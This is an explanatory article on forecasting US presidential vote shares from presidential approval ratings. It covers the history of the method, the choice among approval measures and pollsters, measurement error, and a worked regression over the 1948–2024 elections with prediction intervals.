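# Forecasting US election vote shares from presidential approval ratings

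## Approval ratings, vote shares and the reasons to link them

Some forecasts of American elections predict the vote share of the president's party from a single polling number, the percentage of people who approve of how the president is handling the job. Political scientists have made such forecasts since the 1970s, first for midterm elections to Congress and then for the presidency. The forecasts are a type of structural model, which uses conditions such as approval and economic growth and leaves out polls of voting intention. They are inexpensive to make and available months before election day, but they are based on very few elections.

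### The approval question

The approval rating comes from a question that the polling firm Gallup began asking in the 1930s: "Do you approve or disapprove of the way [president's name] is handling his job ..." Newport and Saad, in *Measuring Presidential Job Approval for 75 Years*, stress how much testing George Gallup, the firm's founder, did before settling on this wording. Some of these trials survive in the data. In September 1938 the firm asked, "Are you for or against Roosevelt today?", and 55.2 percent said they were for him. In October it asked about approval of Roosevelt as president, and 59.6 percent approved. Tufte (1975), in *Determinants of the Outcomes of Midterm Congressional Elections*, averages the two figures and dates the standard wording to 1945.

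The approval rating is the percentage of respondents who say they approve. Because some people give no opinion, approval and disapproval do not add up to 100, and many forecasters prefer net approval, the percentage approving minus the percentage disapproving. Net approval can change while the approval rating stays the same. Gallup's *Examining Presidential Job Approval* lists sixteen polls from George W. Bush's first half-year in office. On February 9–11, 2001, 57 percent approved and 25 percent disapproved, a net approval of +32. On July 10–11, 57 percent again approved, but 35 percent disapproved, so net approval fell to +22. The share with no opinion had dropped from 18 percent to 8. Both measures are subject to sampling error. The margin is usually about three points for a poll of about 1,000 people, so a small change from one poll to the next may not reflect a real change in opinion.

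### Counting the vote

The president's party is the party that holds the White House on election day, whether or not the president is on the ballot. In 2024 it was the Democratic Party, with Joe Biden as president and Vice President Kamala Harris as the candidate. *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 5, 2024* (2025), compiled by the Office of the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives, lists the official count as 74,741,109 Democratic votes and 76,981,695 Republican votes, out of 155,409,352 in all.

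Two-party vote share excludes the 3.7 million votes that went to neither main party. Dividing the Democrats' 74,741,109 votes by the 151,722,804 cast for the two main parties gives them 49.3 percent, compared with 48.1 percent of all votes. The Republicans, with Donald Trump as their candidate, had 49.5 percent of all votes and 50.7 percent of the two-party vote. Forecasters like the two-party figure because the party above 50 percent always has more votes than the other, even in years with a strong third candidate. That party can still lose the presidency, since the Electoral College settles the result state by state.

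The Clerk's table adds up votes by party label, and some states let a candidate run under more than one label, so the candidates' own totals are slightly higher. FOX 35 Orlando's *Popular vote* lists 75.0 million votes for Harris and 77.3 million for Trump. Using these totals changes the two-party share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Lines, residuals and forecasts

In August 2024 about 41 percent of Americans approved of Biden's performance. Harris went on to win 49.3 percent of the two-party vote. An approval rating is plainly not a vote forecast as it stands, and the usual way to turn it into one is a regression line. Plot every past election as a point, with approval along the bottom of the chart and the vote share of the president's party up the side. Then draw the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points add up to as little as possible.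 The line has the form

vote share = a + b × approval rating

where b, the slope, is the number of points of vote that go with one more point of approval, and a sets the height of the line. Algara, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Partisan Collective Accountability during the 2024 US Presidential and Congressional Elections*, give a feel for the size of the slope. Their model also includes the generic ballot, a poll question asking which party's House candidate the respondent would vote for. With the generic ballot held fixed, an approval rating of 41 percent goes with 47.2 percent of the vote, and a rating of 49 percent with 51.5. A point of approval is thus worth a little over half a point of vote, and the president's party reaches half the vote at an approval rating of about 46.

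A residual is the actual result minus the fitted line's value for that election. If the line gives 52 percent and the party wins 50, the residual is −2 points. R², a common summary of the residuals, is the proportion of the variation in past vote shares that the line accounts for. It is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line fits past results no better than their average does.

All of this describes in-sample fit, which is how closely the model matches the elections used to estimate it. In-sample fit makes a model look more accurate than it would be in advance forecasts, because the line is chosen to suit elections whose results are already known. *Forecasting the 2016 Presidential Election*, by the Emory University political scientist Alan Abramowitz, shows how far the two can differ. Abramowitz fitted a model containing approval and two other predictors to the 17 elections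 from 1948 to 2012, and reported an R² of .90 after adjusting for the number of predictors (a perfect fit would be 1). When he predicted each election from 1988 to 2012 using only the elections before it, the average miss was 2.2 points and the largest was 3.3. Even the average miss is larger than the 0.7 of a point by which the Democrats fell short of half the two-party vote in 2024.

Predicting past elections from earlier ones is a fairer test of a model than in-sample fit. The leave-one-out test, which Algara and colleagues use, is also fairer. It drops one election, such as 2020, refits the model to the others, predicts the dropped election, and repeats this for each election. Both tests are still easier than forecasting an election in advance if the forecaster chose the predictors after seeing the election results.

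### Elections as referendums

Retrospective voting is the usual explanation for why approval ratings and vote shares should move together. In this theory, an election is a referendum on the government, in which voters keep or remove the party in power based on its past performance and pay less attention to what the parties promise. The best-known phrase for such an electorate, a "rational god of vengeance and of reward", comes from the political scientist V. O. Key, who used it in a passage doubting that midterm elections fit the description. The president's party loses House seats at almost every midterm, even though voters cannot change the president then. Other scholars of the period thought that voters were only returning to their usual party after the excitement of a presidential year.

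Tufte replied that the drift explains why the president's party nearly always loses ground but not why it loses much more in some years than in others. Voters' judgment of the president might explain the size of the loss. In the 1968 survey data he cited, support for Democratic congressional candidates was about thirty points higher among people who rated President Johnson "very good" than among those who rated him "poor". The gap appeared among both Democratic and Republican voters, so it doesn't simply reflect Democrats favoring both Johnson and their party's candidates. But some third factor could still explain the pattern, since a lukewarm Democrat may be more likely both to rate Johnson poorly and to vote against the party's candidate. A forecaster can accept this uncertainty, because forecasting requires only that approval correlate with votes, not that it cause them.

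A referendum theory could equally support forecasting from economic data, as some forecasters have done. The argument for using approval is that the rating already combines the public's views of the economy and other national conditions. According to Gallup, Americans use their rating of the president as a "repository for their feelings about what ...", and give presidents too much credit in good times and too much blame in bad ones.

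Approval ratings respond to both war and scandal. George H. W. Bush averaged 83 percent in the first quarter of 1991, when the Gulf War was won, and 35 percent in the third quarter of 1992, just before losing to Bill Clinton. Richard Nixon fell from 61 to 44 percent in a single quarter of 1973, as the Watergate revelations reached the front pages. Under Clinton, two influences pulled in opposite directions. Newport and Saad point out that his ratings stayed good through the Monica Lewinsky affair, and Saad credits the booming economy. A forecaster working from a list of conditions would have to estimate how much growth offsets how much scandal, and there have been far too few elections to do that. A forecaster using approval ratings doesn't need that estimate, because the people polled weigh the two themselves.

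Their answers also reflect a good deal of party loyalty, more than in the past. Newport and Saad describe how supporters of the president's party increasingly approve, and supporters of the other party increasingly disapprove, whatever happens. Donald Trump's ratings hardly moved during his first term. This loyalty helps link approval to the vote because it drives both. It also means that ratings may respond less to events than they did in 2001, when 90 percent of Americans approved of George W. Bush after the September 11 attacks.

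Polls of voting intention fluctuate during a campaign, even though approval and the economy, measured in early summer, already predict the result fairly well. *Using Election Forecasts to Understand the Potential Influence of Campaigns* (Enns and Lagodny, 2021) describes two explanations. Andrew Gelman and Gary King argue that the campaign teaches voters to connect their choice with these fundamentals. Peter Enns and Brian Richman think most voters don't need to be taught this, but give little thought to their answers when asked in June about a vote in November. In the same way, people might name a fancy restaurant for a dinner three months away, then consider price and distance on the night. If Enns and Richman are right, the approval question has an advantage over early polls of voting intention because it asks for a judgment people can already make.

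### Why the link could be weak

Approval polls include many adults who do not vote. Gallup weights its samples to match the whole population aged 18 and older, but only 59.0 percent of the voting-age population voted in 2024, according to FOX 35 Orlando. A constant difference in approval between voters and other adults would do little harm, because the regression's intercept would absorb it, but a difference that changes from one election to the next would add to the residuals.

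The sitting president was a candidate in 12 of the 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024. In the other eight, most recently in 2024, voters could punish or reward the president only through a successor, who may not inherit all the credit or blame. At midterms the president is never on the ballot. Algara and colleagues compared approval with the generic ballot over 349 quarters from 1937 to 2024 and found a weak correlation of 0.287, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For example, early in 2002 George W. Bush's approval was 65.8 percent by their measure, but the Republicans had 49.6 percent on the generic ballot.

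Voters also choose between two candidates, while the approval question is about one person. Someone who disapproves of the president can still think the alternative is worse. In 2016, Abramowitz's model gave Trump 51.4 percent of the two-party vote, but Abramowitz advised readers not to believe it. The model assumed that both parties would nominate mainstream candidates who could unite their supporters and run equally competent campaigns. In Gallup's August polling, unfavorable views outnumbered favorable ones by 31 points for Trump and 17 points for Hillary Clinton. Clinton won the popular vote but lost the presidency. Abramowitz's doubts were sound, but they came from his own judgment and could not have been drawn from approval ratings.

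### How the idea developed

John Mueller's article *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970) attributed changes in approval ratings to time in office, international crises, economic slumps and war. Tufte called the analysis flawed, and instead used approval, together with changes in income, to explain the vote at eight midterms between 1938 and 1970.

Lee Sigelman brought the idea to presidential elections in *Presidential Popularity and Presidential Elections* (1979), using the seven contests since 1938 in which the president was running. The correlation between Gallup approval and the president's share of the popular vote was .737. Without 1972, when Nixon won 6.4 points more than his approval would have predicted, it rose to .907. The share of variation accounted for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from 54 percent to 82 percent. Sigelman called 1972 atypical,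 which may be fair, but with only seven elections, the relationship looks moderate or very strong depending on whether that one is included. For 1980, Sigelman suggested that Jimmy Carter would have little chance with approval of 40 percent or below and would probably win with more than 50 percent.

Lewis-Beck and Rice (1982), in *Presidential Popularity and Presidential Vote*, reported that approval in June of the election year predicted a president's vote about as well as Gallup's final pre-election poll did. This made approval useful for forecasting, because the June rating is available months before the election. They also claimed that a rating of 50 percent would ensure reelection, which is a confident rule to base on so few cases.

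Researchers spent the next few years comparing predictors. *An Improved Model for Predicting Presidential Election Outcomes* (Abramowitz, 1988) reports that Richard Brody and Sigelman obtained an R² of .71 in 1983 using the last approval rating before the election. Douglas Hibbs had reached .63 in 1982 using the trend in real income per head, without approval ratings. Michael Lewis-Beck and Tom Rice combined May approval with economic growth in 1984 and reached .82. Part of that gain came simply from using more predictors, since adding one can never lower an unadjusted R². Abramowitz added the time a party has held the White House, and the resulting model became the standard one in the field.

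### The elections available

Gallup fixed the wording of its approval question in 1945. That gives forecasters 20 presidential elections, from 1948 to 2024, and 21 midterms, from 1946 to 2026, though Gallup's series ends in 2025, so the 2026 midterm needs a rating from another source. Forecasters can include earlier elections, as Sigelman did with 1940 and 1944, but only by mixing the standard question with its earlier versions.

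If presidents seeking reelection and successor candidates need separate lines, there are even fewer elections to fit each one, with twelve for the presidents and eight for the successors. Tufte complained in 1975 that so few elections made it hard to choose between rival ways of measuring the same thing. Each decade since then has added two or three presidential elections, and the next is due in November 2028.

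## Choosing which approval figure to use

In September 2026, a forecaster could have chosen among published approval ratings for Donald Trump that differed by as much as 11 points. Morris (2026), in *Poll*, reported 33 percent among all adults, from a survey with the polling firm Verasight. NBC News (2026) reported 41 percent among registered voters, and Rasmussen Reports' *Daily Presidential Tracking Poll* (2026) reported 44 percent among likely voters on the last day of the month. If a point of approval corresponds to a little over half a point of vote share, the lowest and highest figures produce forecasts about six points apart. A forecaster therefore has to choose one kind of figure and use it for both past elections and the coming one.

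### Approval or net approval

The approval rating and net approval differ only in how they handle people who give no opinion. Call the approval rating A and the percentage with no opinion U. Disapproval is then 100 − A − U, and subtracting it from A gives

net approval = 2A − 100 + U

In the two Gallup polls from 2001, the approval rating stayed the same, and net approval fell ten points because the share of people with no opinion fell by ten points. If everyone had an opinion, net approval would equal twice the approval rating minus 100. Using it instead of the approval rating would then halve the fitted slope and leave the forecasts unchanged.

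Halving net approval and adding 50 gives A + U/2, where A is the percentage who approve and U is the percentage with no opinion. Net approval therefore counts half of the people with no opinion as approvers, while the approval rating counts none of them, which treats them as disapprovers. The main argument for net approval is that an even split seems the more natural guess about how these people will vote.

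The argument against it is that U depends heavily on how a pollster asks the question. Ipsos (2026), in the notes to its long-running trend for the *Washington Post*, mentions a version that listed "no opinion" as an answer, with a follow-up asking which way respondents leaned. It also records a switch away from telephone interviews after 2021. Changes like these can move U without any change in how people see the president. In the September polls, 1 percent of Rasmussen Reports' respondents neither approved nor disapproved, compared with 4 percent of Verasight's.

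A third option is to divide approval by the total who gave an opinion, just as two-party vote share leaves out votes for other parties. *Gallup ends its presidential tracking poll* (Agiesta, 2026) compares Gallup's final reading, 36 percent approving and 59 percent disapproving, with a CNN average of 39 and 59. The three-point gap in approval shrinks to 1.9 points among people with an opinion (37.9 and 39.8 percent), so more than a third of it comes from the larger share with no opinion in Gallup's poll.

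Net approval also makes changes look bigger than they are. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), approval of Trump fell six points between June and July, from 38 to 32 percent, while net approval fell nine, from −17 to −26. But net approval has nearly twice the sampling error, so its nine-point fall is no stronger evidence of a real change than the six-point fall in approval. A four-point difference in U shifts A + U/2 by two points, which changes the forecast vote share by about one point.

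### Adults, registered voters or likely voters

The three September figures rise from adults to registered voters to likely voters, but the three pollsters differ in more than whom they asked, so the comparison can't establish that Trump was more popular with people who vote. At the start of the month, Focaldata, polling for the *Financial Times*, found 33 percent approval among registered voters, according to The Standard's *Trump's approval rating drops to lowest yet in FT poll*. That equals Verasight's figure for all adults and is eight points below NBC's for registered voters. Isolating the effect of whom a poll covers would require a single pollster to ask everyone the same question and report each group separately.

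The reason to use approval among voters is that nonvoters do not decide elections. Likely voters should match the electorate most closely, but each pollster has its own method of guessing who will turn out, and the guess can be wrong. The reason to use approval among all adults is that Gallup polled adults, and its series is the only one that covers every presidential election since 1948. A forecaster who uses only registered voters has to start decades later, with even fewer elections, or combine two kinds of data.

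The fitted line accounts for a steady difference in approval between adults and voters only if the forecaster always uses ratings from the same group. If approval is always two points higher among voters, entering their rating into a line fitted to adults' ratings would count the difference twice and put the forecast about a point too high.

### One pollster or an average

In the Quinnipiac series, Trump's approval among registered voters was 38 percent in April 2026, 34 in May, 38 in June and 32 in July. Opinion may have shifted over those months, but it is unlikely to have swung that much. The July poll had 963 respondents and a margin of error of 4.1 points. That margin includes the design effect, which is the precision lost by weighting the sample to match the population, and would be about 3.2 points without it. For the change between two polls with a 4.1-point margin, the margin of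 error is 4.1 × √2, or 5.8 points. The four-point changes in May and June are well within that margin, and the six-point drop in July is just outside it.

Averaging polls reduces the margin of error. Ten independent polls, each with a margin of 4.1 points, would have a combined margin of 4.1 ÷ √10, or 1.3 points. According to Marquette Law School's *Highest highs and lowest lows*, polling averages are widely recognized as a better way to track approval than relying on one pollster.

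But averaging cancels only errors that vary randomly from poll to poll, and some pollsters regularly report higher approval than others. On August 31, 2026, Trump's average approval on RealClearPolitics was "a hair under 40%", according to a column quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's job approval polls have reached a critical point* (2026). Recent polls from Morning Consult, Rasmussen Reports and RMG Research, three firms that usually produce higher ratings, had him at about 44, 42 and 43 percent. An average therefore depends on which firms have published lately. If seven polls have the president at 37 percent and three have him at 43, the average is 38.8. When the three drop out, it falls to 37 even though no one's opinion has changed.

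Averages also differ from one another, though usually by less than single polls do. Ballotpedia's *Trump ends August with 41% approval rating, congressional approval at 16%* (2026) reports an average of 41 percent at the end of August, about a point above the RealClearPolitics average. Ballotpedia's average was 39 percent on August 25. It is unusual for an average to rise two points in under a week, and a change in the mix of polls may explain some of the increase.

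A single pollster with stable methods avoids this problem, since the fitted line absorbs any constant error in its ratings. Gallup's ratings had this advantage for decades. Marquette Law School calls them indispensable for comparing presidents because the question wording hardly changed after the early years. An average of polls is a better measure of the latest rating, but a consistent series matters at least as much for a regression across twenty elections.

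### A summer reading or a late one

Erikson and Wlezien (1996) write in *Of Time and Presidential Election Forecasts* that forecasting is "trivially easy" on election eve, because of polls, and virtually impossible two or four years ahead. Ronald Reagan trailed his eventual opponent in polls taken a year before each of his victories, in 1980 and 1984. The practical question is how long before an election a forecast becomes worth making.

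*Temporal Horizons and Presidential Election Forecasts* (1996), by Christopher Wlezien and Robert Erikson, forecasts the vote from presidential approval and the cumulative growth of income per head. Both predicted the vote especially well when measured shortly before the election, but their power dropped quite quickly at earlier dates. Wlezien and Erikson attribute the drop to the fact that readings from early in the election year were only modest predictors of the same measures just before the vote. They therefore added leading economic indicators, which tend to turn before the wider economy does, to anticipate changes in both predictors. For 1996, the resulting model cautiously predicted that Bill Clinton would win, which he did.

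Recent approval ratings have moved enough between polls to change a forecast. Trump's highest Gallup rating of his first term, 49 percent, came early in the Covid pandemic, and his last before the 2020 defeat was 46 percent (American Presidency Project, 2024). That three-point difference is worth about 1.6 points of vote share. *Trump's job approval rating is low by historical standards* (Gracia and Kiley, 2026) reported 34 percent approval in a survey conducted July 6–12 (Pew Research Center, *Trump's job rating at this point is on par with Biden's*, 2026). *Trump's Approval Is at a New Low* (Lee, 2026) reported that Pew's figure was down to 30 percent by early October. Both figures come from the same pollster, so differences in method don't explain the fall. A forecaster who used the July figure instead of the October one would have overstated approval by four points, which is worth about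 two points of vote share in a presidential year.

An early approval rating, such as July's, leaves larger residuals because approval can change before the election. If approval drifts after July and is equally likely to rise or fall, the slope stays the same. If the July rating includes a temporary swing that fades by November, the slope becomes flatter, because part of what the poll measured has gone by the time people vote.

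Forecasts from earlier approval ratings are less accurate because approval drifts before the election. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.54 and its forecasts from a final approval rating typically miss by 3 points. If approval typically moves 4 points between July and the election, using the July rating adds an error of 0.54 × 4, or about 2.2 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical miss grows from 3 points to 3.7. If approval typically moves 8 points between January and the election, the typical miss from a January rating is 5.3 points.

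On these numbers, waiting from January to July improves a forecast much more than waiting from July to November. People also need an approval forecast more in July than on election eve, when it is most accurate but polls of voting intention measure their choices more directly. The June rating used by Lewis-Beck and Rice was therefore a sensible compromise, even though a later one should be more accurate.

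Approval ratings from just before an election are not always available. The American Presidency Project notes that Gallup's last approval poll before the 1948 election was in late June. A model that uses election-eve ratings must either use the June figure for that year or leave the election out, whereas one that uses June ratings throughout can treat 1948 like the other elections.

### The end of the Gallup series

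Forecasters who relied on Gallup for consistency now need another source. Quinn, Brush and Smith (2026) write in *Updating the Fundamentals* that Gallup discontinued its series in 2025, after 88 years. Marquette Law School counts 2,846 Gallup approval polls over that span, from August 1937 to December 2025. The final rating was Trump's 36 percent that December, but the decision to stop became public later. Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades*, published on February 11, 2026, quotes the company's statement confirming it. In The Independent's *Gallup to end monthly presidential polls after 80 years*, a spokesperson said the change would start in 2026.

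Gallup explained that other organizations now produce and average approval ratings so widely that its own no longer made a distinctive contribution. Agiesta reports that by February 2026, CNN had included 134 polls from other organizations in its tracking of Trump's second term. When Axios asked Gallup about political pressure, the company said it based the decision solely on its research goals and priorities.

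Quinn and colleagues needed approval figures for a midterm forecast of House and Senate seats, so they built a substitute for Gallup's ratings from RealClearPolitics' figures. They report an adjusted R² of 0.97, presumably for how well the RealClearPolitics figures reproduce Gallup's. An R² of 0.97 leaves 3 percent of the variance unexplained, and the typical miss is the square root of that, about 17 percent of the standard deviation of Gallup's ratings (their typical distance from their average). If that standard deviation were 10 points, the substitute would typically be off by 1.7 points, which would shift the vote forecast by about 0.9 of a point. This error is tolerable, and a forecaster can add it to the stated uncertainty.

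A gap that changes over time is harder to deal with. The Daily Herald's *Midterm elections are still a gloomy picture for GOP* gives Trump's RealClearPolitics average as 50.5 percent in January 2025, when Gallup had 47. The average first fell below 40 percent in May 2026, so it was still at 40 or above in December 2025, when Gallup's series ended at 36. The gap was therefore about 3.5 points at the start of the term and at least 4 points at the end of Gallup's series. Switching from Gallup to RealClearPolitics in January 2026 without adjustment would create a false gain of at least four points for Trump.

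Converting one series into the other by regression removes the average gap between them over the years when both existed, but it doesn't correct for the gap being larger under Trump than under earlier presidents. A high R² is little assurance that the gap was stable, because it mostly reflects the big movements that every pollster picks up, such as George W. Bush's fall from 90 percent to 25. Two series can both show changes of that size and still differ by four points for a year.

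### Why measurement error flattens the slope

Every approval reading is the true rating plus some error. When errors are random, they shift the points on the regression chart left or right, and this makes the fitted line flatter than the true one. The highest readings tend to be those where the error happened to be positive. Voters don't respond to a poll's error, so the president's party does a little worse in those elections than the reading would suggest. At the lowest readings the opposite happens. On average, and approximately,

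fitted slope = true slope × var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

Here var means variance, the square of the standard deviation. Var(true) measures how much true approval varies between elections, and var(error) measures how much the readings differ from true approval.

Suppose the true slope is 0.54 and true approval has a standard deviation of 10 points across elections, for a variance of 100. A poll with Quinnipiac's margin of error of 4.1 points, which is 1.96 standard deviations, has a sampling error with a standard deviation of 2.1 points and a variance of about 4.4. The ratio of true variance to total variance is 100 / 104.4, or 0.96, so sampling error alone lowers the fitted slope only slightly, to 0.52.

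Other errors can reduce the slope more. Gallup's methods have changed over the decades, and a poll may fall in an unusually good or bad week for the president. If the total error has a standard deviation of 4 points, the ratio is 100 / 116 and the slope falls to 0.47. When approval is 10 points below its average, the predicted vote share for the president's party is then 0.7 points closer to its average.

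Polling error also weakens the estimated slope more when true approval varies less. Party loyalty may now be keeping ratings in a narrower range than before. If true approval had a standard deviation of only 4 points, Quinnipiac's sampling error alone would cut the slope from 0.54 to 0.42. Someone who fits only recent elections to capture modern voters could therefore find a weaker link between approval and the vote even if the true link had not changed.

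A flattened slope understates how strongly approval and the vote are connected, but it can be the right slope for forecasting. An extreme approval reading is probably extreme partly by chance, and the flatter line reduces its effect on the forecast. That reduction is wrong only if the new reading is more or less accurate than the readings used to fit the line. If a forecaster fits the line to single Gallup polls and then enters a large polling average, which is less noisy, the reduction will be too large and the forecast will be slightly too close to the average result.

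### A seven-point gap in September 2026

Within the same few days, Focaldata's poll for the *Financial Times* had Trump's approval at 33 percent and RealClearPolitics had it just under 40, which gives a sense of how much these choices matter together. *Trump approval hits record low as Democrats extend House lead* (Focaldata, 2026) gives a sample of 2,180 adults. The 33 percent is for the poll's 1,914 registered voters, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

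In the model of Algara and colleagues, which has a slope of 0.54, a seven-point gap in approval changes the forecast vote share by 3.8 points. The model predicts a vote share of 46.7 percent at 40 percent approval and 42.9 percent at 33 percent approval. That difference is more than five times the Democrats' shortfall from half the two-party vote in 2024. Even with the flatter slope of 0.47, the difference would be 3.3 points. There was no presidential election in 2026, so these figures only show what such a gap would do in a presidential year.

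Sampling error in the Focaldata poll could plausibly account for 2.6 of the seven points. Most of the rest must come from differences in method and in the mix of polls, which larger samples would not remove. For a line fitted to Gallup's ratings, the best figure to enter is an estimate of what Gallup would have found, which may differ from both figures. RealClearPolitics was about four points above Gallup when Gallup's series ended, which suggests a Gallup rating of about 36 percent and a vote share of 44.5 percent. That estimate assumes the gap stayed the same for another nine months, which can't be checked directly without new Gallup polls.

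## Fitting presidential vote share to approval alone

The simplest model predicts vote share using only one approval reading per election. With 20 elections, the dataset is small enough to check the whole fit with a calculator. In the figures below, each additional point of approval is associated with about a third of a point of vote share, and a forecast made in June could easily miss by six points in either direction.

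### The data

Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings* lists the percentage approving in each poll since 1945. It has no disapproval figures, so the predictor here is the approval rating rather than the net approval that Abramowitz uses. The table uses the last poll that began in June of each election year. In the 2020 poll, conducted June 8–30, 38 percent approved of Trump.

Vote share here means the president's party's share of the two-party vote. The figures up to 2004 come from Campbell's *The Fundamentals in US Presidential Elections* (2005), and the 2012 figure comes from a later article by Campbell. The 2024 share is the one calculated earlier from the House Clerk's count, and the 2008, 2016 and 2020 shares are calculated the same way from the official national totals. For 1968, Campbell gives 49.8% in one place and 49.6% in another, and the vote totals support 49.6%.

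| Election | President | Party's candidate | Approval in June (%) | Two-party vote (%) | Fitted line (%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Truman | Truman | 40 | 52.3 | 49.2 | +3.1 |
| 1952 | Truman | Stevenson | 32 | 44.6 | 46.5 | −1.9 |
| 1956 | Eisenhower | Eisenhower | 73 | 57.8 | 60.3 | −2.5 |
| 1960 | Eisenhower | Nixon | 57 | 49.9 | 55.0 | −5.1 |
| 1964 | Johnson | Johnson | 74 | 61.3 | 60.7 | +0.6 |
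| 1968 | Johnson | Humphrey | 40 | 49.6 | 49.2 | +0.4 |
| 1972 | Nixon | Nixon | 56 | 61.8 | 54.6 | +7.2 |
| 1976 | Ford | Ford | 45 | 49.0 | 50.9 | −1.9 |
| 1980 | Carter | Carter | 31 | 44.7 | 46.2 | −1.5 |
| 1984 | Reagan | Reagan | 53 | 59.2 | 53.6 | +5.6 |
| 1988 | Reagan | G. H. W. Bush | 48 | 53.9 | 51.9 | +2.0 |
| 1992 | G. H. W. Bush | G. H. W. Bush | 38 | 46.5 | 48.6 | −2.1 |
| 1996 | B. Clinton | B. Clinton | 52 | 54.7 | 53.3 | +1.4 |
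| 2000 | B. Clinton | Gore | 55 | 50.3 | 54.3 | −4.0 |
| 2004 | G. W. Bush | G. W. Bush | 48 | 51.2 | 51.9 | −0.7 |
| 2008 | G. W. Bush | McCain | 28 | 46.3 | 45.2 | +1.1 |
| 2012 | Obama | Obama | 47 | 52.0 | 51.6 | +0.4 |
| 2016 | Obama | H. Clinton | 51 | 51.1 | 52.9 | −1.8 |
| 2020 | Trump | Trump | 38 | 47.7 | 48.6 | −0.9 |
| 2024 | Biden | Harris | 38 | 49.3 | 48.6 | +0.7 |

### Fitting the line

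Write x for approval and y for the vote, with x̄ and ȳ for their averages. The line with the smallest sum of squared residuals has

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

a = ȳ − b·x̄

where Σ means adding up over all the elections, b is the slope and a is the intercept. The top of the first fraction grows when approval and the vote are on the same side of their averages. In 1980 Carter's approval was 16.2 points below average and the vote was 7.0 points below, so that election adds about 113. In 1960 Eisenhower's approval was 9.8 points above average, but Nixon's vote was 1.8 points below, so that election subtracts about 17.

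Average approval over the 20 elections is 47.2 percent and the average vote is 51.66 percent. The top of the fraction comes to 980.4 and the bottom, usually written Sxx, to 2,915.2. The slope is therefore 0.336 and the intercept 35.8:

vote share = 35.8 + 0.336 × approval rating

The squared distances of the votes from their average add up to 496.8, and the squared residuals add up to 167.1. R² is 1 − 167.1/496.8, or 0.66, so approval accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in past votes. The residual standard deviation, s, is √(167.1/18), or 3.05 points. The divisor is 18 rather than 20 because the fit estimates two numbers from the data, the slope and the intercept.

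Campbell fitted the same kind of line to July approval in the 15 elections from 1948 to 2004 and found an intercept of 36.96, a slope of 0.32 and a residual standard deviation of 3.31. Adding five elections and using a slightly earlier approval reading changes these results little. If the share of people with no opinion stayed constant, the slope of 0.336 would correspond to about 0.17 points of vote share per point of net approval.

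The slope is well below the 0.54 in the model of Algara and colleagues, which measures approval differently and includes the generic ballot. The seven-point gap between polls in September 2026 would move a forecast from this line by 2.4 points, compared with 3.8 points in their model.

The 1956 and 1964 elections strongly influence the line. Eisenhower and Johnson had approval ratings above 70 percent, and together they account for 47 percent of the sum of squared deviations in approval (Sxx). Dropping both elections raises the slope only to 0.38. The choice of 2020 rating matters even less. FiveThirtyEight's polling average put Trump's net approval at −15 in late June, which implies approval of about 41 percent. Using 41 instead of Gallup's 38 leaves the slope at 0.34 and R² at 0.66.

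Other data errors could distort the fit more. UMBC's *Data for Question 3*, a class exercise from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, lists Carter's early-July approval in 1980 as 21 percent. Gallup measured 33 percent for July 11–14 and never recorded Carter below 28. Entering 21 for 1980 would flatten the slope to 0.31 but hardly change R², so checking R² would not reveal the error.

### The prediction interval

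A forecast from the line can be wrong because the next election will have its own residual, as every past election has, and because the line is only an estimate from 20 points.

Take the line's error first. At approval x, the line's value can be written as ȳ + b(x − x̄). If the residuals are independent and have variance σ², the variance of ȳ is σ²/n, where n is the number of elections, and the variance of b is σ²/Sxx. Errors in the two are uncorrelated, so the variance of the line's value is

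σ² × (1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

The new election's residual adds another σ². Nobody knows σ, so s stands in for it, and a multiplier t from Student's t distribution allows for the error in s. The 95 percent prediction interval is then the forecast plus or minus

s·t·√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

With 18 degrees of freedom, t is 2.101, so s·t is 6.4 points. At average approval, the square root is 1.02 and the interval extends 6.6 points either way. It widens to 6.9 points at George W. Bush's 28 percent in 2008 and to 7.3 points at Johnson's 74 percent in 1964, because an error in the slope has a larger effect farther from the average.

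Almost all of this width comes from the 1 under the square root, which represents the next election's own residual. If the true line were known exactly, the 1/n and (x − x̄)²/Sxx terms would vanish, but the interval would still be about six points either way. Data from more elections would improve the estimate of the line but would not reduce how far the next election is likely to fall from it.

If a president's approval is 38 percent in June, as Trump's was in 2020 and Biden's in 2024, the forecast for his party is 48.6 percent of the two-party vote, with an interval from 41.9 to 55.2 percent. The lower end would be a worse defeat than any in the table, and the upper end a better result than Bill Clinton's in 1996. On the same assumptions, the president's party has about a one-in-three chance of winning more votes than its opponent.

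A forecaster who ignored approval and predicted the average vote every time would need an interval of 11.0 points either way. Using the June rating cuts that width by about 40 percent. The improvement is much harder to see in recent elections, which have all been fairly close. From 2000 to 2024, the line's average absolute residual is 1.4 points, while guessing an even split every time would have missed by an average of 1.6.

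The interval also assumes that residuals follow a bell curve and that the next election resembles the earlier ones. One of the 20 results, Nixon's in 1972, falls outside its interval, as expected with 95 percent intervals. This is a weak check, because the line was fitted to those same results.

### Does a president need 50 percent?

The fitted line predicts half the vote at 42.3 percent approval. Based on the uncertainty in the line alone, the 95 percent confidence interval for that break-even level is about 37 to 47 percent. Campbell's line breaks even at about 41 percent. Campbell noted that a party could expect half the vote with approval below 50 percent, and thought candidates were generally in good shape once approval reached the mid-40s.

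George W. Bush won reelection in 2004 with 51.2 percent of the two-party vote, although his approval rating that June was 48 percent. A common rule of thumb is that presidents need about 50 percent approval to be reelected, and Gallup called Bush's rating "an ominous sign". *The Time-for-Change Model and the 2004 Presidential Election* (Abramowitz, 2005) reports that his net approval in that poll was only −1.

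The rule is that presidents above 50 percent win and those below it lose. For June ratings, it has held for all five presidents who ran with approval above 50, Eisenhower, Johnson, Nixon, Reagan and Clinton. Below 50, it has failed almost as often as it has held. Of the seven presidents in that group, Truman, George W. Bush and Obama won, and Ford, Carter, George H. W. Bush and Trump lost.

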